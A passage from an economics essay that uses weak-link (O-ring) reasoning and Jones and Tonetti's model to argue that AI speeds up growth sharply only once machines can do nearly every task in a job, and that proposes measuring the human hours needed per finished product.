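Once AI does half of a job quickly, making it another ten times faster barely speeds up the job, but if AI does the whole job, the same improvement makes the job ten times faster. Small gains so far are therefore consistent with very large ones later. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's model. In their fast scenario, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. If machines can never do 5% of tasks, unlimited productivity in the other 95% raises output only about 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

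The disagreement is largely about how soon machines will do the last tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between the forecasts of economists and AI researchers to this issue. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 makes early automation of computer-based work more plausible, but it is little evidence about in-person work such as teaching kindergarten.

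Firms can also change the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues distinguish the short term, when AI speeds up steps within existing jobs, from the long term, when wider use could disrupt work much more. Fradkin and Benzell argue that O-ring reasoning fits an individual worker better than a whole economy, because an economy has many ways around an obstacle. A spacecraft built without O-rings has different weak links from the shuttle's. A company that can't review code fast enough might likewise invest in automatic tests or build software in smaller parts that fail harmlessly.

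Some steps in a job need a person for reasons other than skill. Garicano notes that in radiology, reading the image is only part of managing a patient. An AI that reads images better doesn't change who is legally responsible for a missed tumour. If the law changed who is responsible, hospitals might need far fewer people, even with the same AI.

If bottlenecks are disappearing, finished results should start to catch up with task output. Software releases and their use would grow nearly as fast as coding activity. Scientists would complete more experiments, and their backlogs would shrink. AI's success rate on complete freelance projects would approach its success rate on the separate parts, and clients would accept the results without a person fixing them first.

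The most direct measure is how many hours of human work a comparable finished product requires, including instructions, reviews, exceptions and corrections. *The Last Human Gate* recommends measuring the labour needed for a fixed workload before looking at employment, because a firm may use the saved time to take on more projects. If the hours programmers save on writing code go into reviewing it, the bottleneck has only moved. If total hours per release fall towards zero in firms that have reorganised around AI, those firms no longer need a person to complete the job, even if slower firms keep hiring for years.
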